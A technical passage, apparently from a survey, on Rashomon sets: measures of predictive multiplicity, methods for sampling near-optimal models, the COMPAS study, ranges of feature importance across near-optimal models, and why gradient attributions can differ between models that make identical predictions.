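| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Each model makes one mistake. On each of cases 3, 4 and 5, at least one other model contradicts A, so ambiguity is 3/5, or 60%. B and C each contradict A on two cases and D contradicts it on none, so discrepancy is 2/5, or 40%.

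When there are only two labels and two models disagree on a case, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 40% here. Adding another model with one mistake can't raise the discrepancy. But a fifth model that errs only on case 1 would raise ambiguity to 80%, and a sixth that errs only on case 2 would raise it to 100%. Ambiguity can therefore depend heavily on how many models the sample contains.

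Both measures treat probabilities of 51% and 49% as opposite answers if the cut-off is 50%. Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon introduced in 2022, uses the probabilities themselves. For a case x, it is

C(x) = max over w of [ min over q of Σ wₘ KL(fₘ(x) ‖ q) ].

fₘ(x) is the list of class probabilities from model m, the weights w add up to 1, and KL divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The inner part finds the prediction q that is closest on average to the models' predictions. The outer part chooses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible. With C in bits, 2^C is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and it can't exceed the number of classes.

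If two models give probabilities of 90% and 10% for "yes", the worst-case weighting gives each model half the weight, and the best compromise prediction is 50%. C is 0.53 bits, and 2^C is 1.44. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, C is only 0.0003 bits, although the models still predict different labels.

### Retraining with new seeds

The most common sampler trains the same kind of network repeatedly with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and discards any network whose loss is above the cut-off. Each attempt requires a full training run. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a run took half a second for a small network on credit applications and 66 minutes for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

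A new seed usually changes several things at once. Apicella and colleagues separated three of them: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training (half of them, in this study). For each source of randomness, they trained a pool of 100 networks while holding the other two fixed, and they trained a fourth pool in which all three varied. They repeated this with four batch sizes on five data sets, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 networks. Three data sets were tabular (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms), and two were image collections (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST). They counted a network as near-optimal if its test accuracy was within a tolerance of the best in its pool, and they tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

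On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest sampled sets but the most ambiguity. Varying the data order or dropout gave larger sets whose members agreed more. Set size alone would produce the opposite pattern, because adding models can never lower ambiguity. The sets from varied starting weights were small because those networks varied more in accuracy. On the spoken letters, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the other two sources. The size of a sampled set therefore reflects how consistent training is and doesn't estimate the size of the Rashomon set.

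Feature use followed the same pattern. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave a case the same label and compared the features that four attribution methods ranked highest. On tabular data, these features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. The pools in which everything varied gave similar results to those in which only the starting weights varied.

On images, the three sources differed much less. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Apicella and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional images make chance overlap between important features more likely, but two random selections of 10% of the features share about 10% of their members on average, regardless of the number of features. Apicella and colleagues also note that they used one architecture for tables and another for images, so they can't tell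 whether the type of data or the architecture caused the difference.

The networks in the data-order and dropout pools all started from the same initial weights, so these pools show only how much networks vary around that start. A different start might give more or less variation.

### Varying the settings and the model class

Retraining one architecture leaves out every other type of model. Ewald and colleagues sample across several model classes and their hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses before training, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty. They call the near-optimal models in this wider collection a CASHomon set, after "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization". Their program, TruVarImp, works as follows:

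1. Draw 8,000 random settings for each model class. The classes include penalised linear models, decision trees, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks.
2. Measure the loss for 30 settings per class, and fit a statistical model that predicts the loss of every other setting with a margin of error.
3. Use these margins to sort the settings into near-optimal, not near-optimal and undecided. The cut-off is 5% above the lowest loss, which is itself unknown, so the program also keeps a list of settings that could turn out to be the best.
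4. Measure the setting that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, update the predictions, and repeat.

This saves a lot of computation. Ewald and colleagues measure each setting with ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, which takes 100 model fits, so measuring all 48,000 candidates for a data set takes 4.8 million. On average over nine data sets, TruVarImp identified the near-optimal settings more accurately than random evaluation, ordinary hyperparameter optimisation, and earlier methods for finding regions below a threshold.

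The sampled set for a yes-or-no version of the COMPAS data had 338 models, including 178 sets of boosted trees, 66 neural networks, 52 decision trees and 22 linear models. For bicycle rentals, all 346 models were boosted trees. These counts depend on the ranges of settings and on which settings the program measured, so they are not evidence for one kind of explanation over another.

The Monk2 dataset shows how much the choice of model classes matters. Xin and colleagues listed 106 million near-optimal trees for it, but the CASHomon set contains none. A neural network solves the problem perfectly, so the lowest loss is zero, and the tolerance, set at 5% of that loss, is also zero. Some of the trees that TreeFARMS found for the comparison did worse on test data than a model that predicts the same probability for every case.

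Ewald and colleagues also compared the two kinds of set using a version of Rashomon capacity that applies one weighting of the models to the whole data set. The TreeFARMS sets tended to have higher capacity but worse predictions. On the binary COMPAS data, however, the CASHomon set had both better predictions and higher capacity, so poor models are not the only source of disagreement.

The method still reaches only part of each class. With the data and seed fixed, each setting produces one model, and most near-optimal models can't be produced by any setting. In the earlier example, the two predictors have a correlation of 0.95 and best coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.05. Across the full Rashomon set, the first coefficient minus the second ranges from −1.0 to 1.8. An elastic net, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, can only shrink this difference, so tuning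 its penalties produces near-optimal models with differences only between 0 and 0.4. Ewald and colleagues show the same limitation in a simulated regression.

### Perturbing a trained network

Hsu and colleagues avoid retraining by applying dropout to a trained network. They multiply the output of each unit by a random factor and keep the resulting model if its loss is within the tolerance. In Bernoulli dropout, the factor is 0 or 1, and in Gaussian dropout, it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α.

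People already used dropout after training to estimate uncertainty, but they did not check the loss of the perturbed networks. On the credit data with α at 0.33, this check lowered the variance in predicted scores from 0.0030 when Hsu and colleagues kept every perturbed network to 0.0009 when they kept only the near-optimal ones.

Linear regression shows how to choose α. If every variable has a variance of 1, the average excess loss is α times the sum of the squared coefficients, because independent errors in different coefficients cancel on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a perturbed model is outside the Rashomon set is at most this average divided by ε. The squared coefficients in the example add up to 2.08, so when α is 0.005, at least 79% of perturbed models are near-optimal. Hsu and colleagues prove a similar but looser bound for networks with several layers. In their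 tests, the same amount of noise harmed deeper networks more, while width made little difference.

The table shows their average times in seconds per model. Adversarial search is a method that changes the weights to alter a chosen prediction.

| Data set | Retraining | Adversarial search | Gaussian dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 19.4 | not run | 0.063 |
| Credit Approval | 0.51 | 10.2 | 0.0019 |
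| Mammography | 0.31 | 10.1 | 0.0024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 485 | not reported | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,985 | not reported | 1.3 |

On six tabular data sets, models sampled with dropout mostly disagreed more than retrained models at the same loss. Dropout also produced more near-optimal models on most of the data sets. On Credit Approval, for example, 72% of the Gaussian dropout models were near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.004, compared with 2.7% of the retrained ones.

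That comparison is unfair to retraining because the original network trained for 100 passes over the data, while the retrained ones stopped after 35 to 60 passes on Credit Approval and after one to nine on two of the other data sets. Many of the retrained networks were therefore bound to have a higher loss. A high acceptance rate also doesn't by itself make a method better. Nearly all the models produced by dropout with almost no noise are accepted, because they are near-copies of the original.

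The method's main weakness is that its samples stay close to one network. In the two-predictor example, an α of 0.024 makes the average excess loss equal to the tolerance. A typical perturbation then moves the model by 0.16 along the long axis of the ellipse, which extends 1.00 from the centre. The noise doesn't depend on the shape of the set, so the steep direction limits how large it can be. Hessian Null Space Continuation also starts from one network but gets further by following the flat directions.

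On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining found more diverse models than dropout, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the many separate minima of large networks. They suggest combining the two methods. In one test on CIFAR-10, they compared drawing 100 dropout models from a single trained network with drawing 20 from each of five. The share of images on which the predicted score could vary by as much as 0.5 rose from around 20% with one network to 50% with five.

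### Training models to differ

One can train models to disagree instead of waiting for random models to do so. Adversarial weight perturbation, the search method in the table, starts with a trained network and takes gradient steps that raise its score for one class on one case, stopping when the loss reaches the cut-off. It repeats this for every class and case. Hsu and Calmon proved that the Rashomon capacity of a case depends on at most as many models as there are classes, so a few extreme models are enough if the search finds the right ones.

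This method found the most disagreement on all four data sets where Hsu and colleagues ran it, but was the slowest. At about ten seconds per model, searching in both directions for each of the 164 test cases in Credit Approval would take nearly an hour. The resulting models are deliberately extreme, so they can't show how a typical member of the Rashomon set behaves. The search can also miss models that can't be reached by gradually improving the original network.

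*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the idea to networks that first predict concepts people can understand, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, and then classify the image from those concepts. The method trains small add-on modules (adapters) with an objective that rewards diversity in the concepts, and it saves models during training, so one training process produces many equally accurate models. These models were more diverse than those from the baseline methods, and the method used much less memory. But it covers only a slice of the Rashomon set, because small adapters limit how much the models can change and the objective doesn't reward differences unrelated to the concepts.

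### Why agreement in a sample proves little

Even if every sampled model supports an explanation, another near-optimal model might contradict it. If 100 independent training runs all produce networks that support the explanation, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such runs would contradict it. But the Rashomon set can contain many models that the training procedure never produces, so this bound does not apply to the whole set.

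In the two-predictor example, a thousand models retrained by ordinary least squares would all support the claim that the second coefficient is at least half the first, because least squares has only one solution here, with coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8. Every near-optimal elastic net also supports the claim, because its second coefficient is at least 63% of its first. But a model with coefficients of 1.34 and 0.66 contradicts it, and that model's loss is only 0.002 above the best. Neural networks can also agree because the sampling method reaches only some of the near-optimal models. In the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues, for example, retrained versions stayed much closer to the original than versions steered away from it.

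Singh and Castillo studied forecasts of reoffending for 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. They found that many similarly accurate models can agree much more than the theoretical worst case suggests. This is evidence that a large set need not lead to arbitrary decisions. However, they searched for models with small differences in error rates between groups rather than for models that disagree, so other near-optimal models might disagree more. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. The assigned risk also depends on which models are sampled, because adding a model can lower it but never raise it.

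Any estimate from a sample understates the true ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon capacity, because these depend on the most extreme models. A higher estimate of them therefore means better coverage. Hsu and colleagues state this for all measures of disagreement, but it is not generally true of averages, some of which they also use. In the table of four models, A, B and C disagree with one another on 40% of cases on average, but adding D, which matches A, lowers the average over all pairs to 33%.

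### Checking a sampled set

Before interpreting any disagreement, the analyst should confirm that the sampled models are near-optimal on data not used to train or select them. A ResNet-50 tested by Hsu and colleagues had a loss of 0.0014 on training data and 2.16 on test data, so a small change in one is a poor guide to the other. Apicella and colleagues used the same test data to select networks and to measure how much those networks disagreed. Testing the networks on separate cases would show whether they are still about equally accurate.

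A second sampler can find near-optimal models that the first one misses. In the two-predictor example, retraining and tuning never produce a counterexample to the claim, but about one in ten of the near-optimal models from Gaussian dropout, with α at 0.024, contradicts it. The second sampler should differ substantially from the first, for example by using a new architecture or a perturbation method, which could reach other parts of the set. Another hundred seeds would mostly repeat the first sample.

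It also helps to plot disagreement against the number of models. If the curve is still rising, the sample is too small even to capture the disagreement this sampler can find. If the curve is flat, more models from this sampler would add little, though another sampler might find more. Apicella and colleagues justified their pools of 100 networks by resampling them. The typical standard deviation of the share of near-optimal networks was 0.097 with 10 networks and 0.032 with 100. This supports their estimates of set size, but they did not run the same check for ambiguity, which may need more models to level off.

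A plot of ambiguity against the tolerance can mislead when the pool of models is small. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity stopped rising at moderate tolerances, and Apicella and colleagues infer that a few models capture most of the diversity. But accuracy within each pool of 100 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. A tolerance of two or three points would already admit almost all the networks in a pool, so raising it further would add almost none. To measure ambiguity at a higher tolerance, the analyst has to draw new models whose loss falls in the newly allowed range.

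The most demanding check is to search directly for a counterexample. Write the claim as a quantity g(w) that is positive when the claim holds, such as the second coefficient minus half the first. Then minimise

g(w) + C × max(L(w) − cut-off, 0),

where C is a large penalty, starting from several different trained models. If g falls to zero or below while the loss stays within the cut-off, the claim fails. Lowering the cut-off and repeating the search gives an upper bound on the critical tolerance. For the two-predictor claim, the exact value is 0.0018, less than a twentieth of the tolerance of 0.05. For a linear model with squared loss and a claim of this kind, the problem is convex, so a search that finds nothing proves that no counterexample exists. For a neural network, the search may simply have stopped in the wrong place.

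## Testing a feature-importance claim across the set

Suppose an analyst reports that a trained model relies more on one variable than on another. The claim is true of that model if the first variable's importance score minus the second's is positive. It is true of the whole Rashomon set only if this difference is positive in every near-optimal model, so the analyst has to look for the near-optimal model with the lowest difference. An exact search also gives the critical tolerance, which is the extra loss of the best model that contradicts the claim.

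### Critical tolerances in a linear model

For a linear model with squared loss, a short formula replaces the search. In the example with two predictors correlated at 0.95, the best coefficients are β̂ = (1.2, 0.8) and the minimum loss is 1.00. Many claims about the coefficients have the form cᵀβ > 0. For the claim "predictor 1 has the larger coefficient", c is (1, −1).

Moving from β̂ to β̂ + δ raises the loss by δᵀMδ. To contradict the claim, the move has to lower cᵀβ by at least cᵀβ̂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a move of given loss can lower it:

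(cᵀδ)² ≤ (cᵀM⁻¹c)(δᵀMδ).

The critical tolerance is therefore

ε* = (cᵀβ̂)² / (cᵀM⁻¹c).

Here M⁻¹ has 10.26 on its diagonal and −9.74 off it, which gives these results:

| Claim | Nearest model that contradicts it | Critical tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor 1 has the larger coefficient | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.004 |
| Coefficient 2 is positive | (1.96, 0) | 0.062 |
| Coefficient 1 is positive | (0, 1.94) | 0.140 |
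| The coefficients add up to more than zero | (0.20, −0.20) | 3.90 |

The same inequality gives the range of cᵀβ over the set as cᵀβ̂ ± √(ε cᵀM⁻¹c). At a tolerance of 0.05, the sum of the coefficients, which is the predictors' joint effect, stays within 2.00 ± 0.23. Their difference runs from −1.01 to 1.81, so either predictor can have the larger coefficient.

The nearest model without a positive second coefficient is the best model that leaves out predictor 2. The critical tolerance of 0.062 is therefore the rise in loss from dropping that predictor and retraining. In any model class, retraining without a variable can test the claim that every near-optimal model uses it. With neural networks, retraining gives only an upper bound on the critical tolerance, because a better network without the variable may exist.

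### Permutation importance

Coefficients are hard to compare across different kinds of model, so Fisher and colleagues divide a model's loss with the feature scrambled by its ordinary loss. They call this ratio model reliance (MR).

In the scrambled data, each case keeps its outcome and its other variables but takes the chosen variable's value from another case. Fisher and colleagues average the loss over all n(n − 1) pairs of different cases instead of using one random shuffle. An analyst can also scramble several variables as a group, or use the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio.

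For a linear model with two predictors, the reliance on predictor 1 is

MR₁ = 1 + 2β₁(Cov(y, x₁) − β₂Cov(x₁, x₂)) / L(β).

In the example, the covariances of the outcome with the predictors are 1.96 and 1.94. The best model has a reliance of 3.88 on predictor 1 and 2.28 on predictor 2. Scrambling predictor 1 nearly quadruples the loss, but dropping it and retraining raises the loss by only 14%, because predictor 2 can replace most of what predictor 1 contributes. Scrambling measures how much this one model relies on predictor 1, while retraining measures how well another model could do without it.

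### Model class reliance

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR over the Rashomon set. If the upper end is low, no near-optimal model in the class relies heavily on the variable, and if the lower end is high, all of them do. At a tolerance of 0.05, the range in the example is 1.50 to 7.80 for predictor 1 and 1.02 to 5.22 for predictor 2.

The ratio is awkward to minimise directly, so Fisher and colleagues choose a number γ and minimise γ times the ordinary loss plus the scrambled loss over the whole model class. If the minimum, h, is not negative, every model whose ordinary loss is at most T has a reliance of at least h/T − γ. For predictor 1, where T is 1.05, γ = 20 gives a lower bound of 1.44 and γ = 10 gives 1.48. A binary search finds the best γ, about 13.1, which gives 1.50. A near-optimal model attains this bound, so 1.50 is the true lower end of the reliance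 range.

When γ is positive, this minimisation is equivalent to ordinary training on an enlarged data set of suitably weighted real and scrambled cases. The upper end is harder because the search has to favour models with a high scrambled loss, which can make the problem non-convex even if ordinary training is convex. Fisher and colleagues can still solve it for linear models and for kernel regression, a flexible method that predicts from each case's similarity to a list of reference cases. Computing either end for neural networks is an open problem. Finding a near-optimal network shows only that the range extends at least as far as that network's reliance.

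Zhong and colleagues study sparse additive models, which have the same asymmetry. They measure a variable's importance by the average size of its bin coefficients, weighted by the share of cases in each bin. They find the lowest value by linear programming, which is standard and fast but cannot find the highest. If a variable has only a few bins, one can find the highest value by fixing a sign for each coefficient, maximising the resulting weighted sum over the ellipsoid, and repeating this for every combination of signs. Five bins require 32 calculations, each with a simple formula.

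### What the finite-sample bounds guarantee

A range computed from a sample can differ from the population range for two reasons. Some models are near-optimal in only one of the two, and the sample also gives an imperfect measure of each model's reliance. Fisher and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population's upper end is no higher than the sample's upper end at a larger tolerance, plus a correction for the error in measuring reliance. The larger tolerance is

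ε_out = ε + 2B√(ln(3/δ)/(2n)),

where B is the most that a model's loss on a single case can differ from the reference model's. A matching bound holds for the lower end. These outer bounds don't depend on how complex the model class is, since they only have to ensure that the population's two extreme models fall inside the enlarged sample set.

The sample range may still be too wide, because its extreme models may have overfitted the data. The outer bounds don't rule this out, so Fisher and colleagues also prove inner bounds, which use a smaller tolerance. Unlike the outer bounds, these depend on the complexity of the model class, because proving them requires ruling out overfitting by any model in the class.

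The guarantees are too weak to use as intervals. With 2,873 cases and δ at 0.05, the tolerance rises by 0.053B. If outcomes and predictions both run from 1 to 10, squared errors can differ by up to 81, so the increase could be 4.3, about half the variance of scores spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Fisher and colleagues use the guarantees only to show that the sample range is a sensible estimate. They get their intervals from the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data.

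### The recidivism results

The sample of 2,873 comes from Fisher and colleagues' study of COMPAS, which used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. The researchers used the other 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel regressions, train the reference model and fix the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated loss. They then scrambled the variables in two groups.

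| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after retraining without the group, divided by the original loss | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over the Rashomon set | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Race and sex look almost irrelevant if we examine only the reference model. Another near-optimal model could rely on them more, with its loss rising by as much as 56% when they are scrambled (a reliance of 1.56). But every near-optimal model relies on the second group more than that, with a reliance of at least 1.77. The bootstrap intervals for these two values overlap, so this conclusion is less secure than the gap between them suggests. Resampling the difference between the two reliances within each model would be a more direct test.

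The value 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, near-optimal or not, because the class limits how much its models' predictions can vary. COMPAS could therefore rely more on the second group than the range allows. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between groups. Any influence of race through prior convictions is counted in the second column.

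### What separate ranges hide

In the two-predictor example, every near-optimal model depends heavily on the pair of predictors. Scrambling both together gives a reliance range of 7.59 to 9.28. The ranges for the individual predictors don't show this, because they start at 1.50 and 1.02, but no near-optimal model has low reliance on both. When the reliance on predictor 1 falls to 1.50, the reliance on predictor 2 rises to 5.22.

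Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by representing each near-optimal model as a point whose coordinates are its reliances on each variable. The cloud is the set of these points. When the cloud is plotted for two variables at a time, a downward slope means that one variable can replace the other, and an upward slope means that models tend to rely on both or neither.

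For a linear model with uncorrelated predictors, the cloud is an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Dong and Rudin illustrate this with two predictors whose correlations with the outcome are 0.4 and 0.5, and a tolerance of 5% of the lowest loss. By their formula, scrambling the first predictor raises the loss by 0.18 to 0.46, and scrambling the second raises it by 0.33 to 0.67. The ranges overlap, and some near-optimal models rely more on the first predictor than on the second, even though the two are uncorrelated. An ellipse still approximates the cloud well when the correlation between the predictors is 0.2, but poorly when it is 0.5.

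Other model classes require a search or a sample. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin draw 500 sets of coefficients from a box around the best model and discard those whose loss is above the cut-off. They fit an ellipsoid to the rest, draw again from a slightly larger ellipsoid, and repeat until the share of accepted models stabilizes. For trees on yes-or-no data, they start from the best tree and reverse its predictions, beginning with the groups of cases where a reversal adds the fewest errors.

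Such reversals can make importance jump. Suppose a tree makes 200 errors on 1,000 cases, and scrambling x1, a yes/no feature that is "yes" in half the cases, raises this to 240, so the tree's reliance on x1 is 1.20. Two groups of cases differ only in x1, and the tree predicts "yes" for both. The true outcome is "yes" for 30 of the 50 cases in the first group and 120 of the 140 in the second. Reversing the prediction for the first group adds 10 errors, which is just within a 5% tolerance. But the tree now uses x1 to tell the two groups apart, so after scrambling, half of the second group gets the first group's prediction of "no". The scrambled errors rise to 295 and the reliance to 1.40. Clouds for trees can therefore split into clusters, with no near-optimal tree at the importance values in between.

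In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues extended the cloud to interactions by scoring how strongly each near-optimal model combines features. A common score is the rise in loss from scrambling two variables together, minus the rises from scrambling each alone. When predictors are correlated, this score can be nonzero even if the model contains no interaction. In the best two-predictor model, it is 7.81 − 2.88 − 1.28 = 3.65, although the model only adds its two terms.

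A cloud is hard to read with more than a few variables. *Partial Order in Chaos*, by Laberge and colleagues, keeps only the comparisons on which all near-optimal models agree. If every model ranks feature A above B and B above C, then every model also ranks A above C, so the agreed comparisons form a partial order. Pairs on which models disagree stay unranked.

A partial order that keeps only the comparisons on which all models agree can preserve a ranking that separate importance ranges would obscure. If one model gives A and B importances of 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the ranges overlap but both models rank A first. Adding models can only remove comparisons, so a partial order from a sampled set may contain comparisons that do not hold across the full set. In the two-predictor example, the ranking by permutation importance disappears at a tolerance of 0.0042, almost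 the same tolerance at which the ranking by coefficients disappears.

### Resampling and unmeasured variables

A range of importance values doesn't show whether a value occurs in one near-optimal model or in nearly all of them, and it changes if the data change. In 2023, Donnelly and colleagues proposed the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Parikh describes as averaging over both the choice of model and the variation between samples. The analyst resamples the data many times, finds the Rashomon set for each resample, and computes a variable's importance in every model. The pooled results form a distribution that gives the share of models in which the importance exceeds any chosen value.

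In the two-predictor example, resampling matters when the tolerance is small. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and every part of the ellipse has equal weight. At a tolerance of 0.004, no near-optimal model in the original sample gives predictor 2 the larger coefficient. Across resamples, the centre of the ellipse moves, and the share of models in which predictor 1 has the larger coefficient falls to about 92%. At a tolerance of 0.05, that share is about 68% with or without resampling, because the ellipse is much longer than the distance its centre moves.

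Neither percentage is the probability that predictor 1 matters more, because both depend on how the analyst weights the models.

Resampling cannot correct for an unmeasured variable. Suppose the outcome is 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ + z, where z equals x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. If the data omit z, the coefficient on x₁ picks up its effect, and the best coefficients are 1.2 and 0.8 with a loss of 1.00, as in the example. At a tolerance of 0.05, every near-optimal model has a first coefficient of at least 0.48. The range therefore excludes the correct value of 0.2, and collecting more data without z would not change this.

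This also limits causal readings of importance. Fisher and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no treatment with no unmeasured confounders, the true average-outcome function's reliance on the treatment depends on the treatment's causal effect. For example, if half the patients receive a treatment that would raise any patient's outcome by 2, and the unexplained variance is 1, the reliance is 3. If a confounder is missing, this result no longer applies. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, also by Donnelly and colleagues, extends importance ranges to this situation. According to Parikh, its bounds are the first to account for near-optimal models, limited samples and omitted variables together.

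### Two readings of a wide range

A wide range may mean that the ranking from a single model is unreliable, that the tolerance is too loose, or that the set contains models nobody would accept. The number of cases often helps to decide between these explanations.

Fisher and colleagues point out that the profile likelihood interval, a standard confidence interval, is a range over a Rashomon set. For a correctly specified linear model with noise variance σ², a tolerance of about 3.84σ²/n gives a 95% interval. If a linear claim has critical tolerance ε*, then nε*/σ² is the square of the number of standard errors between cᵀβ̂ and zero.

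With 100 cases, the difference between the two coefficients in the example is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.63, so the data don't support a ranking. A tolerance of 0.05 is close to the statistical tolerance of 0.038. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.20 and the ranking is just significant at the 5% level. The statistical tolerance falls to 0.0038, which makes 0.05 13 times too large for deciding what the data can distinguish. At a tolerance of 0.05, the difference ranges from −1.01 to 1.81 at both sample sizes, but the width of that range is misleading only with 1,000 cases.

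A looser tolerance is still right for someone asking what other analysts might reasonably produce, if those analysts would accept that much extra loss. It can also protect against using the wrong model class. Fisher and colleagues simulated curved relationships and fitted linear models to them, with a tolerance of 10% of the noise variance. Their intervals for the true function's reliance kept the intended 95% coverage up to moderate curvature, where ordinary bootstrap intervals began to fail, but were two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. With strong curvature, both methods failed. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

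Implausible inputs can also widen a range. In the example, the two predictors typically differ by about 0.3, but scrambling one of them creates cases where x1 is 2 and x2 is −2. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of reliance that swaps values of x1 only between cases with the same x2. When exact matches are rare, they predict x1 from x2 and swap only the prediction errors, which assumes these errors don't depend on x2.

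In the best model, reliance on predictor 1 falls from 3.88 to 1.28 under the conditional measure. Over the set, the range shrinks from 1.50–7.80 to 1.11–1.43 for predictor 1 and from 1.02–5.22 to 1.01–1.23 for predictor 2. Most of the original width therefore came from cases that would rarely occur. The ranges still overlap, though, and the ranking fails at a tolerance of 0.016, so it also fails at 0.05.

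Inspecting the model that contradicts the claim also helps. The nearest model that contradicts the ranking has coefficients of 1.00 and 1.00, which are not strange enough to justify rejecting it. In other cases, the model may perform badly on new data or violate a known fact about the problem, such as that a dose cannot reduce exposure. The analyst can then exclude all models with that fault and recompute the range, preferably using a rule fixed before seeing which claims it helps.

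The choice of model class needs the same scrutiny because importance can vary substantially between classes, as Ewald and colleagues found. A narrow range within one class may therefore miss near-optimal models from another. In Parikh's example from the FICO credit data, scrambling a summary of external risk raises the loss of boosted trees by 18%, while logistic regression relies on a measure of revolving debt, and scrambling that measure raises its loss by 23%. But models described as "comparable" are not always near-optimal. In the same example, random forests have an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.757, compared with 0.801 for logistic regression, so a tolerance of 0.02 in AUC would exclude the forests.

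If a range remains wide at a justified tolerance and with plausible models, the next step is to find out whether more data would narrow it. Poiret and colleagues found that the explanations they compared converged as the samples grew, which suggests that much of the disagreement in small samples was statistical. In the two-predictor example, more cases justify a smaller tolerance, but the correlation between the predictors still makes the ranking fragile. An experiment that varied the predictors independently would help more, because with the same coefficients and no correlation, the critical tolerance for the ranking rises from 0.004 to 0.08.

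## Testing explanations of single predictions and of a network's internal workings

Feature importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole data set, whereas an attribution explains one prediction. Under some popular attribution methods, two networks can give every input the same probabilities and still have different attributions, so attributions vary across the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero.

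### Different gradients with identical predictions

A classifier usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j).

The simplest attribution is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the input, which measures how fast the logit changes as each feature changes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this gradient can be changed arbitrarily without changing the model's probabilities or loss. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, but it also adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient.

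Suppose a lender's model has a logit of 2x₁ for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", where x₁ is income and x₂ is age. The gradient of the "approve" logit is (2, 0), so only income matters. If we add 10x₂ to both logits, the gradient becomes (2, 10), and age looks five times as important as income. If we instead subtract 2x₁ from both original logits, the "approve" logit is always 0 and no variable seems to matter. For any given applicant, all three models predict the same probability of approval.

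The difference between the two logits is 2x₁ in all three models, so its gradient is always (2, 0). The gradient of the probability p is also the same in all three, at 2p(1 − p) times (1, 0). Analysts can therefore avoid the problem by explaining a logit difference, a probability or the loss. (Probability gradients are tiny when the model is confident. At p = 0.999 the income gradient is only 0.002.)

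Ordinary networks allow such shifts in their last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so a last hidden layer with 512 units creates 512 exactly flat directions of the loss, plus one for the biases. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy never moves along these directions, because the updates for the different classes add up to zero. Unless the loss penalizes large weights, the sum of the classes' weights therefore keeps its random starting value, so it can differ between training runs for reasons unrelated to the data.

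*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with equal outputs but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) constructs such a pair by altering VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits tend to highlight the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities are the same as before the alteration. The paper extends much of its argument to methods that use finite differences instead of gradients, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers.

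This makes it puzzling that logit gradients usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. When they trained networks to make this implicit model fit the data better, the gradients became more informative, though accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they made it fit worse, the gradients deteriorated. If they are right, a convincing logit gradient may show what a class looks like rather than how the network tells it apart from other classes.

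### Models that agree only on realistic inputs

Explaining probabilities leaves a second problem. Real inputs often lie on or near a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Most combinations of pixel values, for example, look like noise and never occur as photographs. The loss depends only on predictions at real inputs, but a gradient also measures how the prediction changes when an input moves off the surface.

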